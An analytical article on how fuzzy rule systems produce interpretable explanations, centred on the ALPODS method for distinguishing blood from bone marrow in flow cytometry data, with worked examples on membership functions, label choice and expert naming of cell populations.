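Fuzzy rules can also be learned first and then used to form the clusters. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues did this with written descriptions of paintings, adapting an earlier algorithm. The program scatters artificial cases among the real ones and learns fuzzy rules that tell the two kinds apart. A rule that picks out real cases must describe a region where they are dense, and so a cluster. The program takes the strongest rule and uses the degree to which each case satisfies it as that case's membership in the first cluster. It then removes the cases with a membership above 0.5 and repeats the process with the rest until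 none remain, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters. A case's memberships don't have to add up to 1, so an unusual case can have a low membership in every cluster.

*Interpretable Style Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Clustering* (2025) distinguishes an earlier method, TSK-FC, from most others in this family. In those others, the rules are only an intermediate tool, and other calculations help to form the clusters. In TSK-FC, fuzzy inference on the rules controls the whole process, so the rules are intrinsic to the clustering.

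Lopes de Souza and colleagues fit a surrogate decision tree to clusters that another algorithm has already formed. They measure the tree's fidelity to the clustering, which they call accuracy. The tree can also answer "cluster 1 or cluster 2", and the user decides how bad that answer is when the clustering had chosen cluster 1. Given these preferences, the explanations were satisfactory up to 93% of the time. However, the trees don't cover outliers. The clustering method can leave a case out of every cluster, but the tree places every case in at least one, so a physician would get an ordinary-looking explanation for the cases that most need a second look.

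Images have no named columns such as CD45 or SS from which to build conditions. A neural network turns each image into a long list of unnamed numbers, and a projection onto one of them would mean nothing to a physician. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) instead builds the rules on prototypes, typical examples that each stand for a group, in a large model for gastrointestinal images. A condition can then take the form "the image resembles prototype 7", which a physician can check only after recognizing what the prototype and the image have in common. Earlier prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, which explain a decision by pointing to similar parts of known images, train the prototypes and the underlying network together. According to the paper, this makes it impossible to tell whether good results come from good prototypes or from changes in the network. The paper also uses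 its rules to find where artificial medical images differ from real ones, prototype by prototype.

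## How does the ALPODS method turn cell measurements into rules?

ALPODS, short for "algorithmic population descriptions", turns cell measurements from samples of known origin into a few rules, each describing one population of cells. It divides the cells step by step, with a condition on one marker at a time, and uses the origin of the samples to choose the conditions. In the preprint's abstract, Ultsch and colleagues write that it classifies cases by "clusters, i.e., subpopulations". The journal version's abstract has only "subpopulations", which is the better word because ALPODS doesn't use a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means or FCM.

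ALPODS looks only for cells that are more common in one class of sample than in the other, so a cell type that is equally common in blood and marrow produces no rule, even if it forms a clear cloud. A rule also does not have to match exactly one cell type. Of the five populations that Ultsch and colleagues list for the Dresden samples, two are subsets of granulocytes (white blood cells full of granules), and another mixes hematogones (precursors of B cells) with some lymphocytes.

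### The training table

The program draws the same number of events from every sample in a dataset and puts them in one table. The Marburg table has 700,000 events (50,000 from each of 14 samples), and the Dresden table has 440,000 (10,000 from each of 44). The program labels each event with the class of its sample, so two identical T cells get different labels if one comes from a "marrow" sample and the other from a "blood" sample.

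ALPODS only needs populations to which one class contributes more events than the other, so it doesn't have to classify such cells one by one, which nobody could do. For example, myeloid progenitor cells made up 43% of the events in Marburg's marrow samples and 5% in its blood samples. In a table with equal numbers of marrow and blood events, about 43/(43 + 5) = 90% of these cells come from marrow.

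### Choosing a condition

At each step the program works on one population, which at first is the whole table. It tries several conditions on each marker, such as "SS is above 2.5", and picks out the events that satisfy each condition. It then makes two calculations.

The first is a Bayes decision, which assigns the selected events to their more probable class. *Trustworthy and Self-explanatory Artificial Intelligence for the Classification of Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*, by Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, describes the parent population as the prior and the selected subpopulation as the posterior. Suppose 60% of the events in the parent population come from marrow and 40% from blood. If 75% of the marrow events satisfy a condition but only 12.5% of the blood events do, then

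> P(marrow | condition) = (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125) = 0.9

and the program assigns the subpopulation to marrow. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, no other assignment has a lower expected cost.

The decision would have been "marrow" for the parent population too, so it doesn't show whether the condition helped. For that the program uses the Simpson index, the probability that two events drawn at random belong to different classes. Ecologists use it to measure the diversity of species. With two classes in shares p and 1 − p, it is

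> S = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A 60/40 mix has an index of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, and a 90/10 mix has an index of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The index is highest, at 0.50, for an even mix, and is 0 when only one class remains. Ultsch and colleagues also describe it as the probability of belonging to a population combined with the probability of not belonging. That product, p(1 − p), is half as large as the index but ranks the mixes in the same order. Ordinary decision trees often use the same index, called "Gini impurity", so it doesn't by itself distinguish ALPODS from them.

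The published pseudocode doesn't define "plausible" conditions, give the threshold for a "significant" index, or give the formula that compares a population with its subpopulation. The choice of formula matters for rare cells. For example, one condition might select 5,000 events from a parent population of 10,000 with the same 60/40 mix, and another might select 500, with both selections 90% marrow. If the program compares only the class mixes, both conditions lower the index by 0.30. A standard decision tree also considers the events left behind and weights each side by its size, which makes the drops 0.18 and 0.01. Comparing only the mixes would suit a method that has to find cells making up 1% or 2% of a sample, but it would also let more chance findings through.

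### Growing the network

When a condition passes the threshold, the program adds an arrow from the population to the subpopulation and labels it with the condition. It then treats the subpopulation as a new population and goes through all the markers again. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way arrows in which no path returns to its starting point. Unlike in a decision tree, several arrows can lead to the same population, because different sequences of conditions can select the same cells. For example, "CD45- and then CD34+" selects the same cells as "CD34+ and then CD45-".

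The order of conditions can matter during the search. Early progenitor cells, for example, made up 8% of marrow events and 1% of blood events in Marburg, and two of their conditions are CD45- and CD34+. Suppose, with invented figures for the intermediate steps, that 30% of marrow events and 24% of blood events are CD45-, and that 10% of marrow events and 3% of blood events are CD34+. Starting with CD45- lowers the index only from 0.50 to 0.49, which may not pass the threshold. Starting with CD34+ lowers it to 0.36, and adding CD45- then lowers it to 0.20. The program can therefore find the population by starting with CD34+, even if it rejects CD45- as a first condition. It would miss a population if neither condition changed the class mix by itself.

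Each condition concerns a single marker, so every population is a box from the start and ALPODS loses no information through projection. But it still takes several boxes to cover a tilted cloud of cells, and each box has its own rule.

The descriptions of the search don't quite agree. The pseudocode follows every condition that passes the threshold, so one event could belong to several populations. In the accompanying text, the program selects one variable at each step, and Ultsch and colleagues conclude that no event belongs to more than one population. In their paper on FlowXAI, Thrun and colleagues likewise describe rules that divide the data by the most informative features at each level. If populations overlapped, a later vote among them would count some cells twice.

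Growth stops when all the events in a population belong to one class, or when the population contains less than a preset share of the data, typically 1%. The pseudocode also limits the depth of the network. A population where growth stops becomes a leaf and takes the class of most of its events. Pure populations must be rare in this task, since blood and marrow contain many of the same cells, so the size limit probably ends most paths.

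In the Marburg table, 1% is 7,000 events. Progenitor B cells, at 0.3% of blood events and 2.0% of marrow events, make up about 1.15% of the table, or 8,000 events, barely above the limit. A smaller group can still become a leaf, but only if a single condition separates it from a population above the limit. The limit could therefore make it hard to find cells that make up 0.1% of the data and take several conditions to isolate.

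### Shortening the rules

A path from the whole table to a leaf can mention the same marker several times. The program merges such conditions into one interval:

> SS > 1.0, CD33 > 3.0, SS < 5.0, SS > 2.5 → SS between 2.5 and 5.0, CD33 > 3.0

The condition SS > 1.0 disappears because SS > 2.5 is stricter. With yes-or-no limits, the short version selects the same events as the long one, but it no longer shows the order of the steps or how much each changed the class mix. Ultsch and colleagues took the idea from fast-and-frugal trees, which psychologists use to model people who decide by checking a few cues in turn.

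The published rules express the intervals in signs. As with the rule for myeloid progenitor cells, the signs in the preprint often differ from those in the journal version:

| Population | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Subcellular events (Marburg) | SS--, HLA-DR--, CD45-, CD117not+, CD33- | SS-, HLA-DR-, CD45-, CD117not(+), CD33- |
| Thrombocyte aggregates (Marburg) | SS-, HLA-DR--, CD13-, CD117not(-), CD34not(--), CD117not(+) | SS-, HLA-DR-, CD13-, CD117not(-), CD34not(-), CD117not(+) |
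| Mature granulocytes (Dresden) | SS++, CD7-not(--), CD117+, CD13+not(++) | SS+, CD7not(-), CD117+, CD13+ |

In the preprint by Ultsch and colleagues, "CD13+not(++)" appears to describe an interval that is high but not very high. The journal version has only "CD13+", with no upper limit. It also has "CD7not(-)" in place of "CD7-not(--)", which meant low but not very low. The new label looks like "not low", although a note under the table explains "not(-)" as weak, unspecific staining.

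Losing the double signs also affects whether the rules exclude each other. In the preprint, subcellular events are SS-- and thrombocyte aggregates are SS-, which could mean the two populations occupy different ranges of side scatter. In the journal version, both are SS-, and no other pair of conditions separates them. An event with some CD34 and CD117 but little of every other marker could satisfy both rules.

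### Selecting about seven populations

The network can contain far more populations than a physician would want to read about. To rank them, the program calculates an effect size for each population, by default the absolute value of Cohen's d:

> d = (mean in marrow − mean in blood) / standard deviation

The means are presumably the population's average percentages in the two groups of samples, and the standard deviation measures how much the percentages vary within a group. A rare population can outrank a common one. With invented standard deviations of 20 points for myeloid progenitor cells and 0.7 points for progenitor B cells, d is (43 − 5)/20 = 1.9 for the first and (2.0 − 0.3)/0.7 = 2.4 for the second. But each class has only seven samples, so a d of about 2 has a standard error of about 0.65, and these two populations could easily swap ranks in another set of samples.

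Next, the program has to decide how far down the ranking to go. Ultsch and Lötsch (2015), in *Computed ABC Analysis for Rational Selection of Most Informative Variables*, adapted a method from economics that divides items into an "important few" (set A), a middle group (set B) and a "trivial many" (set C). Users of ABC analysis had previously set the boundaries by judgement. The computed version derives them from the values:

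1. Sort the values from largest to smallest.
2. After each item, note the "effort", which is the share of items taken so far, and the "yield", which is their share of the total value.
3. Plot yield against effort, and find the point on the curve nearest to the ideal of no effort and full yield.
4. Find the point at which the curve's slope falls to 1, where another item adds no more than an average one.
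5. End set A at whichever of these points comes first.

Suppose ten populations have effect sizes of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 10. The first three are 30% of the populations and account for 72% of the total. Their distance from the ideal point is √(0.30² + 0.28²) = 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the first two and 0.45 for the first four. The fourth population's effect size of 0.8 is also below the average of 1.0. Set A therefore consists of the first three.

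ALPODS repeats the analysis on set A until the number of populations falls within 7 ± 2, a range that Ultsch and colleagues take from a 1956 paper on human memory. If a network had 300 populations with effect sizes spread evenly from zero upwards, successive rounds would keep about 123, 58, 28, 14 and 7. *Recursive computed ABC (cABC) analysis as a precise method*, by Lötsch and Ultsch (2023), presents the repeated analysis as a general way to reduce a feature set to an informative minimum.

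ALPODS kept at most five populations for Marburg and five for Dresden. It ranks each population separately, so it can keep two populations that always rise and fall together, even though the second adds little information. Experts then name each remaining population, for example "thrombocyte aggregates".

### What "SS+" means

The signs in the rules also have a fuzzy version. Its membership function is the posterior probability of a class, given the measured value. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two classes in the data, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are their densities at the value x (how thickly each class's events lie there), then

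> f(x) = p₁ g₁(x) / (p₁ g₁(x) + p₂ g₂(x))

Take an event at a side scatter where marrow events have a density of 0.30 and blood events a density of 0.10. If both classes make up half of the data, the degree of "SS+ in bone marrow" is

> (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.75

If marrow makes up only 20% of the data, it is

> (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.43

The cell and the instrument's reading are the same in both cases, but the event has gone from mostly "SS+" to mostly not, so the meaning of "SS+" depends on the class mix. The boundary also shifts with the mix. If side scatter follows a bell curve around 2 for blood events and around 3 for marrow events, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the degree passes 0.5 at a side scatter of 2.5 when the classes are equally common. When marrow makes up 20% of the data, it passes 0.5 at 2.85.

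The training tables contain equal numbers of blood and marrow events, but the proportions change inside the network. In a population that is already 90% marrow, the densities of 0.30 and 0.10 give a degree of 0.96. If the program recalculates the curve for each population, "SS+" can mean different things in different rules, unlike a label in Wang and Mendel's grid.

A posterior probability can fall as the measured value rises. Suppose blood events are centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and marrow events on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two classes are equally common, the degree is 0.77 at a side scatter of 3 but only 0.06 at 5, because the few events that far out come mostly from the more widely spread blood class. A haematologist would read "SS+" as "high side scatter", and an event at 5 does have high side scatter. The function measures how typical a value is of marrow,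 which matches "high" only when the curve keeps rising.

For the published example, Ultsch and colleagues report a decision limit of 2.5 and an "indecisive" range from 2.4 to 3.2. They consider this range an advantage because the program doesn't have to treat values within it as clear. "SS-" is the negation of "SS+", so the further a value lies below 2.5, the better "SS-" fits.

Defining the minus sign as a negation does not work for every rule. The rule for thrombocyte aggregates requires CD117 to be both "not(-)" and "not(+)". If "-" were the negation of "+", the first condition would have some degree d and the second would have 1 − d. The smaller of the two cannot exceed 0.5, so no event could satisfy the rule well. The two signs for CD117 must therefore have separate curves, with room between them for weak staining.

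### From percentages to "many" and "few"

The diagnosis concerns a whole sample, so the program next calculates the percentage of events in each selected population. It does this for a further selection of patient data, the "extended learning set", and compares blood samples with marrow samples. It then applies the same posterior formula to these percentages, instead of to side scatter, to produce the curves for "many" and "few".

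Ultsch and colleagues publish the average percentages but not these curves. This example therefore assumes that the percentages in each class follow a bell curve around the Marburg averages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for thrombocyte aggregates and 0.7 for progenitor B cells. It also assumes that blood and marrow samples are equally common. The invented sample from the first worked example had 2.72% thrombocyte aggregates and 0.98% progenitor B cells, so its aggregates are "many" to degree 0.65 and its progenitor B cells are "few" to degree 0.64. The straight ramps gave 0.60 for both.

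The curves for whole samples depend on the class mix too. In a laboratory where only one sample in ten is mostly blood, both degrees would fall to 0.17. A physician there would see neither "many" nor "few" for a sample that received both words in another laboratory. This may be right for a diagnosis, since blood is less likely in the first laboratory, but it is odd for words that seem to describe a count.

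The explanation "many (thrombocyte aggregates) and few (progenitor B cells)" joins the two degrees with "and". Taking the minimum gives 0.64, the highest value any t-norm can give, because a t-norm's result never exceeds its smaller input. Yet two independent pieces of evidence for blood should support the diagnosis more strongly than either does alone. If the percentages are independent within each class, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.77.

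The program can recover this value by also calculating the product for marrow and dividing blood's product by the sum of the two. The product is 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.42 for blood and 0.35 × 0.36 = 0.13 for marrow. Blood's share is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.13), or about 0.77 using the unrounded products. When the classes are unequal in size, the result is wrong because each degree already includes the class shares, and multiplying the degrees counts those shares twice.

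### From populations to a diagnosis

Each selected population now acts as a small expert with an opinion on the sample. Ultsch and colleagues write that the "fuzzy conjunction" of these experts determines the diagnosis, but in their tests a majority vote decided between blood and marrow. The two procedures can disagree. Here is an invented sample with the five Marburg populations, in which each degree for marrow is 1 minus the degree for blood:

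| Population | Degree for blood | Degree for marrow |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombocyte aggregates | 0.6 (many) | 0.4 (few) |
| Progenitor B cells | 0.6 (few) | 0.4 (many) |
| Subcellular events | 0.6 (many) | 0.4 (few) |
| Myeloid progenitor cells | 0.3 (few) | 0.7 (many) |
| Early progenitor cells | 0.1 (few) | 0.9 (many) |
| **Votes** | 3 | 2 |
| **Minimum** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Product** | 0.006 | 0.040 |

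The vote gives blood, but a conjunction gives marrow with either t-norm. Three populations slightly favour blood, while the early progenitor cells strongly indicate marrow, and a vote counts each population equally regardless of strength. The journal version adds that the rules can be used in a Mamdani system, a classic type of fuzzy controller from the 1970s.

Ultsch and colleagues think the main advantage of their approach is that it can explain the case for and against a diagnosis. For this sample, the case for blood would be "many thrombocyte aggregates, few progenitor B cells and many subcellular events", and the case against it would be "many myeloid progenitor cells and many early progenitor cells". If the degrees were shown beside the words, a haematologist could see that the minority has the stronger evidence.

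A majority vote depends only on whether each degree is above or below 0.5. An ordinary cut-off at that point, such as 2.35% for thrombocyte aggregates in the example with equal classes, would produce the same vote. The fuzzy curves can still show how clear each opinion was, but in this version they don't change the diagnosis.

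## Where do the practitioners' words come from?

The reason "many (thrombocyte aggregates) and few (progenitor B cells)" contains two quantities and two names. Each name stands for a combination of measurements, and the rule behind it consists of labels on single measurements, such as "SS-". In ALPODS, these words come from different people, and different things set their limits:

| Word | Example | Who chose the word | What sets its limits |
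|---|---|---|---|
| Label on one measurement | "SS-" | Flow cytometrists, by convention | Class frequencies among the training events |
| Name for a combination | "progenitor B cells" | Clinical experts, after the program had found the population | The conditions of the rule |
| Quantity | "few" | The designers of the program | Class frequencies among the sample percentages |

FlowType, which Ultsch and colleagues compared with ALPODS, also produces conditions such as "CD34+" and "CD34-", but it sets the limit between them without using the diagnosis. It splits each marker's values into a low and a high group with a one-dimensional clustering algorithm. If that algorithm is k-means, the limit lies halfway between the averages of the two groups. K-means finds two groups even where there is only one, so if no cell carried CD34 and the background glow followed a bell curve, half the cells would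 still count as "CD34+", which to a haematologist means that they carry the marker.

A person has to look at each population to name it, which limits how many a system can have. FlowType tries every combination of "+", "-" and "not used", and an average of 2,744 populations remained after two rounds of filtering. Ultsch and colleagues considered this too many even to start looking for explanations. ALPODS kept five populations for Marburg, and the experts could name them all.

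### When does a word fit its fuzzy set?

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar point out in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that the choice of words in fuzzy rules is arbitrary in principle, as long as the same word always goes with the same fuzzy set. A program would make the same decisions if its designers replaced "many" with "blue" in every rule. But readers already have a concept of "many", and they use it to interpret the rule. Zadeh uses the term "cointension" when the fuzzy set and the reader's concept pick out similar things. In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, Mencar (2009) equates interpretability with cointension.

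The direct way to test cointension is to ask practitioners to what degree a word applies to particular values. Suppose a haematologist says that 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% thrombocyte aggregates are "many" to degrees 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The ramp from the first worked example gives 0.14, 0.41, 0.68 and 0.95. The two sets of degrees never differ by more than about 0.2, so this haematologist would rarely misread the word. Another haematologist might put the whole transition from 0 to 1 above 5%.

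Alonso and colleagues describe an index for classifiers that doesn't require asking anyone. It rests on the assumption that people read rules as logical statements, and it measures how far a rule base obeys the laws of logic. Take these two rules:

> IF thrombocyte aggregates are many AND progenitor B cells are few, THEN peripheral blood.
>
> IF thrombocyte aggregates are many AND progenitor B cells are not few, THEN peripheral blood.

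A reader will conclude that many aggregates are enough for "blood". Suppose a sample's aggregates are "many" to degree 1 and its progenitor B cells are "few" to degree 0.5, so also "not few" to degree 0.5. With the minimum, both blood rules fire at 0.5. If the strongest rule decides, a marrow rule that fires at 0.6 wins. The reader's shortened rule would have fired at 1 and given "blood", so a reader who understands every word can still predict the wrong verdict.

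The index, too, has a limitation, because it does not detect whether words are used with their usual meanings. If a programmer swapped "many" and "few" throughout the rule base, the logic would hold as well as before.

### Constraints on labels

Designers can't interview every future reader, so they usually constrain the fuzzy sets instead. Mencar and Fanelli (2008), in *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation*, surveyed the proposed constraints and found no agreement on which to adopt, because people differ about what makes a fuzzy set interpretable. But some constraints appear in most lists, and Alonso and colleagues explain the reasons for them.

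Three constraints apply to a single fuzzy set. At least one value should fit the word completely, so that the word has a typical example. The membership curve should have no jumps. A value that lies between two others should fit at least as well as the worse of the two. Memberships from fuzzy c-means can violate the third constraint, because they may fall to 0 and then rise again. The posterior curves in ALPODS can violate the first. In the earlier example with widely spread blood events, the degree of "SS+" peaks at 0.80, so no event fits it completely.

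Other constraints apply to all the labels of one variable together. There should be few enough labels to remember, at most nine and usually three to five. Their order on the scale should match the meaning of the words, with "low" before "medium" and "medium" before "high". Values with a special meaning, such as the ends of the scale or the freezing point of water, should be typical examples of some label.

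The labels should also be distinguishable, and together they should cover the whole range. These requirements conflict because well-separated curves leave gaps. A common compromise is to let neighbouring curves cross at a degree of 0.5. On a CD45 scale from 0 to 6, "low", "medium" and "high" could be triangles with peaks at 0, 3 and 6, each falling to 0 at its neighbour's peak. They cross at 1.5 and 4.5, so every value fits at least one label to a degree of 0.5 or more. If the designer made "medium" run only from 2 to 4 and ended "low" at 2, no label would apply to a value of 2.

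Designers often apply the same threshold to the rules, requiring at least one rule to fire at 0.5 or more for every case. If the t-norm is the minimum and there is a rule for every combination of labels, the coverage of the single variables guarantees this. That coverage isn't enough with the product t-norm, because a rule with two conditions fires at only 0.25 when a case fits each condition to degree 0.5.

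Most of these constraints concern shape and spacing, so a set of labels can satisfy them even when the words are wrong. For body temperature, "low", "normal" and "high" could peak at 38, 39 and 40 °C. The labels would be distinct, in the right order and without gaps, but a patient with a fever of 38 °C would have a "low" temperature. The constraint about special values would rule these labels out only if somebody had specified that 37 °C is normal.

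### Choosing the nearest stock word

If an algorithm has learned a fuzzy set, the designer can name it by linguistic approximation, which means choosing the word with the most similar membership curve from a list of words whose curves are known. Designers can measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which they also use when merging fuzzy sets.

Suppose the stock for CD45 has three words. "Low" is 1 up to 1.5 and falls to 0 at 3. "Medium" is a triangle from 1.5 to 4.5 with its peak at 3. "High" rises from 0 at 3 to 1 at 4.5 and stays there until the scale ends at 6. The algorithm has learned a triangle from 2.1 to 5.1 with its peak at 3.6. Its index is 0.04 with "low", 0.47 with "medium" and 0.24 with "high", so the rule becomes "CD45 is medium".

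The learned condition is far from a perfect match for the stock "medium" curve. An event with a CD45 value of 4.5 isn't "medium" at all on the stock curve, but it satisfies the learned condition to degree 0.4. A reader who knows the stock curves would think the rule doesn't apply to this event.

The word can also change when the curve hardly does. If data from another group of patients moved the learned triangle up by 0.3, its index would be 0.32 with "medium" and 0.34 with "high", so the condition would become "CD45 is high". A designer could require an index of at least 0.5 for any word, but then neither version of this condition would have a label.

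Nápoles (2021) uses a simpler method that maps fuzzy clusters to an ordered set of predefined symbols. It then calculates a confidence value for each rule to account for the uncertainty of turning numbers into symbols. But order alone is a weak basis for choosing a word. On a ward where every patient has a fever, the lowest of three temperature clusters might be centred on 38.5 °C and would still be called "low".

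### Hüllermeier's objection and some replies

Hüllermeier doubts that fuzzy sets learned from data deserve words at all. An algorithm places the sets where they make its predictions most accurate, without regard to meaning. The data are a random sample, and a few outliers can shift the sets. It is therefore unclear whether any meaningful word fits the result, "let alone" a word that different users understand in the same way. Showing the curves instead of words would overload the user with technical detail, and showing words assumes that somebody has already solved the problem. (Hüllermeier has a separate objection to the size of accurate rule bases.)

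This stems from a change in who writes the rules. An expert who writes "temperature is high" in a rule for dyeing polyester knows what "high" means there. When an algorithm writes the rule, the expert goes from being the model's "producer" to its "consumer" and has to work out what the word means. Alonso and colleagues describe a similar change. Until about 1990, designers worked mainly with experts' knowledge and took readability for granted. In the 1990s they turned to learning rules from data, and these rules were rarely as readable as they had hoped. Stepin, Suffian and colleagues, in *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, also warn that words not grounded in meaning can undermine an explanation.

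Designers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the words before the learning starts, as Wang and Mendel did with their grid, but what the words mean then depends on how they are fixed. *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez, 2026) defines "low", "medium" and "high" by the distribution of the data. "Low" fits fully for the lowest 20% of values and fades out at the median, "medium" peaks at the median, and "high" fits fully for the top 20%. These labels are easy to explain and outliers hardly affect them, but they are relative to the data. If a hospital admitted only patients with severe anaemia, a fifth of them would still have fully "high" haemoglobin.

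An expert can also write the rules in words, with only the exact position of the curves fitted to the data. Hüllermeier mentions that other researchers did this successfully with the dyeing rules. But tuning can move the curve for "high" away from what the expert meant by the word. Alonso and colleagues describe an index that measures this shift by comparing each tuned curve with the original on how far it has moved, how much its width has changed and how similar the areas are.

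Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues derive more from the data than that, but they design their clustering method to produce fuzzy partitions that satisfy several interpretability constraints. The number of labels can vary from one variable to another. They report very compact rule bases with good accuracy. The constraints answer the part of Hüllermeier's objection that concerns misshapen or overlapping sets, but a physician might still put the border of "high" somewhere other than where the clustering put it.

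### "Few segments" in a flight descent

The choice of words can go wrong even when domain knowledge guides it. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (Noroozi, Sethunge et al., 2025) bases its fuzzy sets partly on aviation knowledge and partly on the behaviour of another model. In a continuous descent, an aircraft descends from cruising altitude with little thrust and few level stretches, which saves fuel and reduces noise. Noroozi and colleagues collected data on 1,094 flights into Doha and divided each arrival into segments. They called a flight's adherence "low" if fewer than 30% of its segments met the standard for a continuous descent.

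They first trained conventional classifiers on 29 features of the flights and the weather. For the best of them, CatBoost, they calculated SHAP values, a kind of attribution score that estimates how much each feature pushed a prediction towards one class or the other. Three features clearly mattered most. Each received three fuzzy sets, whose limits roughly follow the points where the SHAP values changed direction:

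| Feature | Range in which SHAP values favour good adherence | Limits of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average descent rate | Above about 0.02 | "Low" below 0.026, "High" above 0.044 |
| Number of segments | Below about 200 | "Few" below 238, "Many" above 767 |
| Average change of heading | Above about 1° | "Straight" below 1.375°, "Complex" above 2.125° |

The program gives each value the label that fits it best and then discards the degree of fit. In effect the labels have sharp limits, and the curves only determine where those limits lie. The resulting 14 rules classified 90.5% of flights correctly. CatBoost reached 90.8% with the same three features and 92.2% with all 29.

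So the labels reduce accuracy only slightly, but it is doubtful that a pilot or an air traffic controller would understand them as intended. Noroozi and colleagues define a segment as the part of a route between two consecutive waypoints. A controller who thinks of published waypoints would hardly expect "few segments" to describe a route with 237 segments. With counts this high, the segments are more likely the stretches between the aircraft's recorded positions, in which case the count also depends on how often the tracking service recorded a position. The number of segments is also the denominator of the adherence percentage, so the connection between the two could be partly a result of the arithmetic.

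The descent rate has a similar problem. Its stated unit is feet per nautical mile, but an aircraft on a standard three-degree path loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, not 0.05. The figures make sense as gradients (height lost divided by distance flown). A pilot would consider a steady three-degree descent normal, but its gradient of 0.052 falls in the rules' "High" range.

The SHAP values don't help with this, because they show where CatBoost's predictions change, and speakers may set the limits of a word's meaning elsewhere. The limits in the rules also differ from those in the SHAP values. A flight with 220 segments has "few" segments, which is mostly a good sign in the rules, but its SHAP value for that feature already points towards low adherence.

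### When speakers disagree

Even labels that come straight from practitioners may have more than one meaning. Ultsch and colleagues, for example, describe the CD45 signal of myeloid progenitor cells as "dim", but only compared with other myeloid cells. The same brightness could count as strong among the precursors of red blood cells, which carry little CD45. In the same paper, the CD45 signal of leukaemic cells is called "moderately expressed" and the CD13 signal of the progenitors "weak", and it is unclear whether "dim", "weak" and "moderate" are three levels or one. Published measurements of how much laboratories differ in their use of "dim", "bright" and "positive" are hard to find, so the size of the problem in flow cytometry is unknown.

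Laboratories that disagree slightly about where a label such as "+" begins can disagree more about a quantity such as "many". Suppose that thrombocyte aggregates make up 4% of the events in a sample, and that their values on one marker are normally distributed with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One laboratory starts "+" at 2.5 and another at 3.0. If the rule requires a "+", the first laboratory counts 73% of the aggregates, or 2.9% of all events, and the second counts 34%, or 1.4% of all events. On the ramp from the first worked example, the aggregates are "many" to degree 0.65 in the first laboratory and 0.24 in the second.

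The engineer Jerry Mendel has long argued that words mean different things to different people and that a fuzzy set should show this. An ordinary membership function can't, because it gives a single degree for each value. Mendel's alternative, the interval type-2 fuzzy set, has an upper and a lower curve, and the gap between them represents the disagreement. A researcher can construct one by asking many people where a word begins and ends on a scale and fitting the two curves to their answers.

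For example, three laboratories might describe "dim" CD45 with triangles that peak at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 and fall to 0 one unit away on each side. An event with a value of 3.0 is then "dim" to degree 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the set gives it the interval from 0.5 to 1. If the rule's other condition holds to degree 0.8, the minimum gives a firing strength between 0.5 and 0.8. A rival rule that fires at 0.4 loses under all three definitions. A rival at 0.6 wins under two and loses under the third, and the physician could see from the interval that the result depends on the definition. Many programs, however, average the two ends before they choose a class, which hides this dependence.

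Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also tested interval type-2 sets, but they capped the lower curve at a degree of 0.8 instead of deriving it from different speakers, so the intervals don't represent measured disagreement. They used rules about the tone of a text, such as "positivity is high", to predict which cluster the text belonged to. For comments by stroke patients, average accuracy under one training objective was 70% with the intervals and 66% without them. Under another, it was 64% either way. The intervals made little practical difference, since accuracy varied by 6 to 9 percentage points between runs.

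### What an expert's name adds

A name such as "myeloid progenitor cells" replaces a list of conditions with a cell type that haematologists already know well. These cells develop in the marrow, so they should be more common there, and they are. Ultsch and colleagues report that experts used such knowledge to check the distribution of each population and found it plausible. They couldn't have done this with an unnamed box of marker values. The check also answers part of Hüllermeier's objection, because specialists can judge the finished population without having to agree on where each "+" begins.

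But a name carries more information than the rule behind it. The published rule for thrombocyte aggregates, for example, includes neither of the conditions that define a thrombocyte, CD45- and CD42+. The experts recognized the population from plots of its events, and they may well have been right about the samples they saw. But the program then counts every event that meets the rule's conditions, whether or not it is a thrombocyte aggregate.

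This matters most when the samples change. The Marburg and Dresden samples came from patients without any sign of marrow disease, but physicians who worry about diluted marrow are often looking for leftover leukaemia cells. If the Marburg rule were applied to these physicians' samples, leukaemic cells with little HLA-DR and CD13 but some CD34 and CD117 could meet its conditions. The explanation would be "many thrombocyte aggregates", and the physician would have no reason to suspect that leukaemic cells were among them.

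The name experts give a cell population can imply the diagnosis. In the task of distinguishing leukaemic from healthy marrow, experts named the main population "blast cells". These cells have a lot of CD34 and CD117 and a moderate amount of CD45, and Ultsch and colleagues call "blast cell" another term for "leukemia cell". But healthy marrow also contains a few blasts, the normal early forms of blood cells, and many of them have the same pattern of markers. The rule selects immature cells and doesn't test whether they are malignant. Blasts indicate leukaemia when they make up more than 20% of the marrow. The explanation should therefore say "many blast cells", because a reader who takes "blast" to mean "leukaemia cell" could be alarmed by even a few.

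Designers can test a name before they rely on it. Two experts could name the same populations independently, without knowing which class each population is typical of. They could also be allowed to answer "unknown", since the expert's task in ALPODS is to give every relevant population a meaningful name, which may encourage a best guess. A laboratory could also stain a few samples for a marker that the rule leaves out, such as CD42, and check how many of the selected events carry it.

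### Rules phrased by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used large language models to turn fuzzy rules into prose. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (2026) reviews 70 studies from November 2022 to June 2026 that combine fuzzy logic with language models, 40 of which use fuzzy rule-based systems. However, the review is mainly about what fuzzy logic can do for language models.

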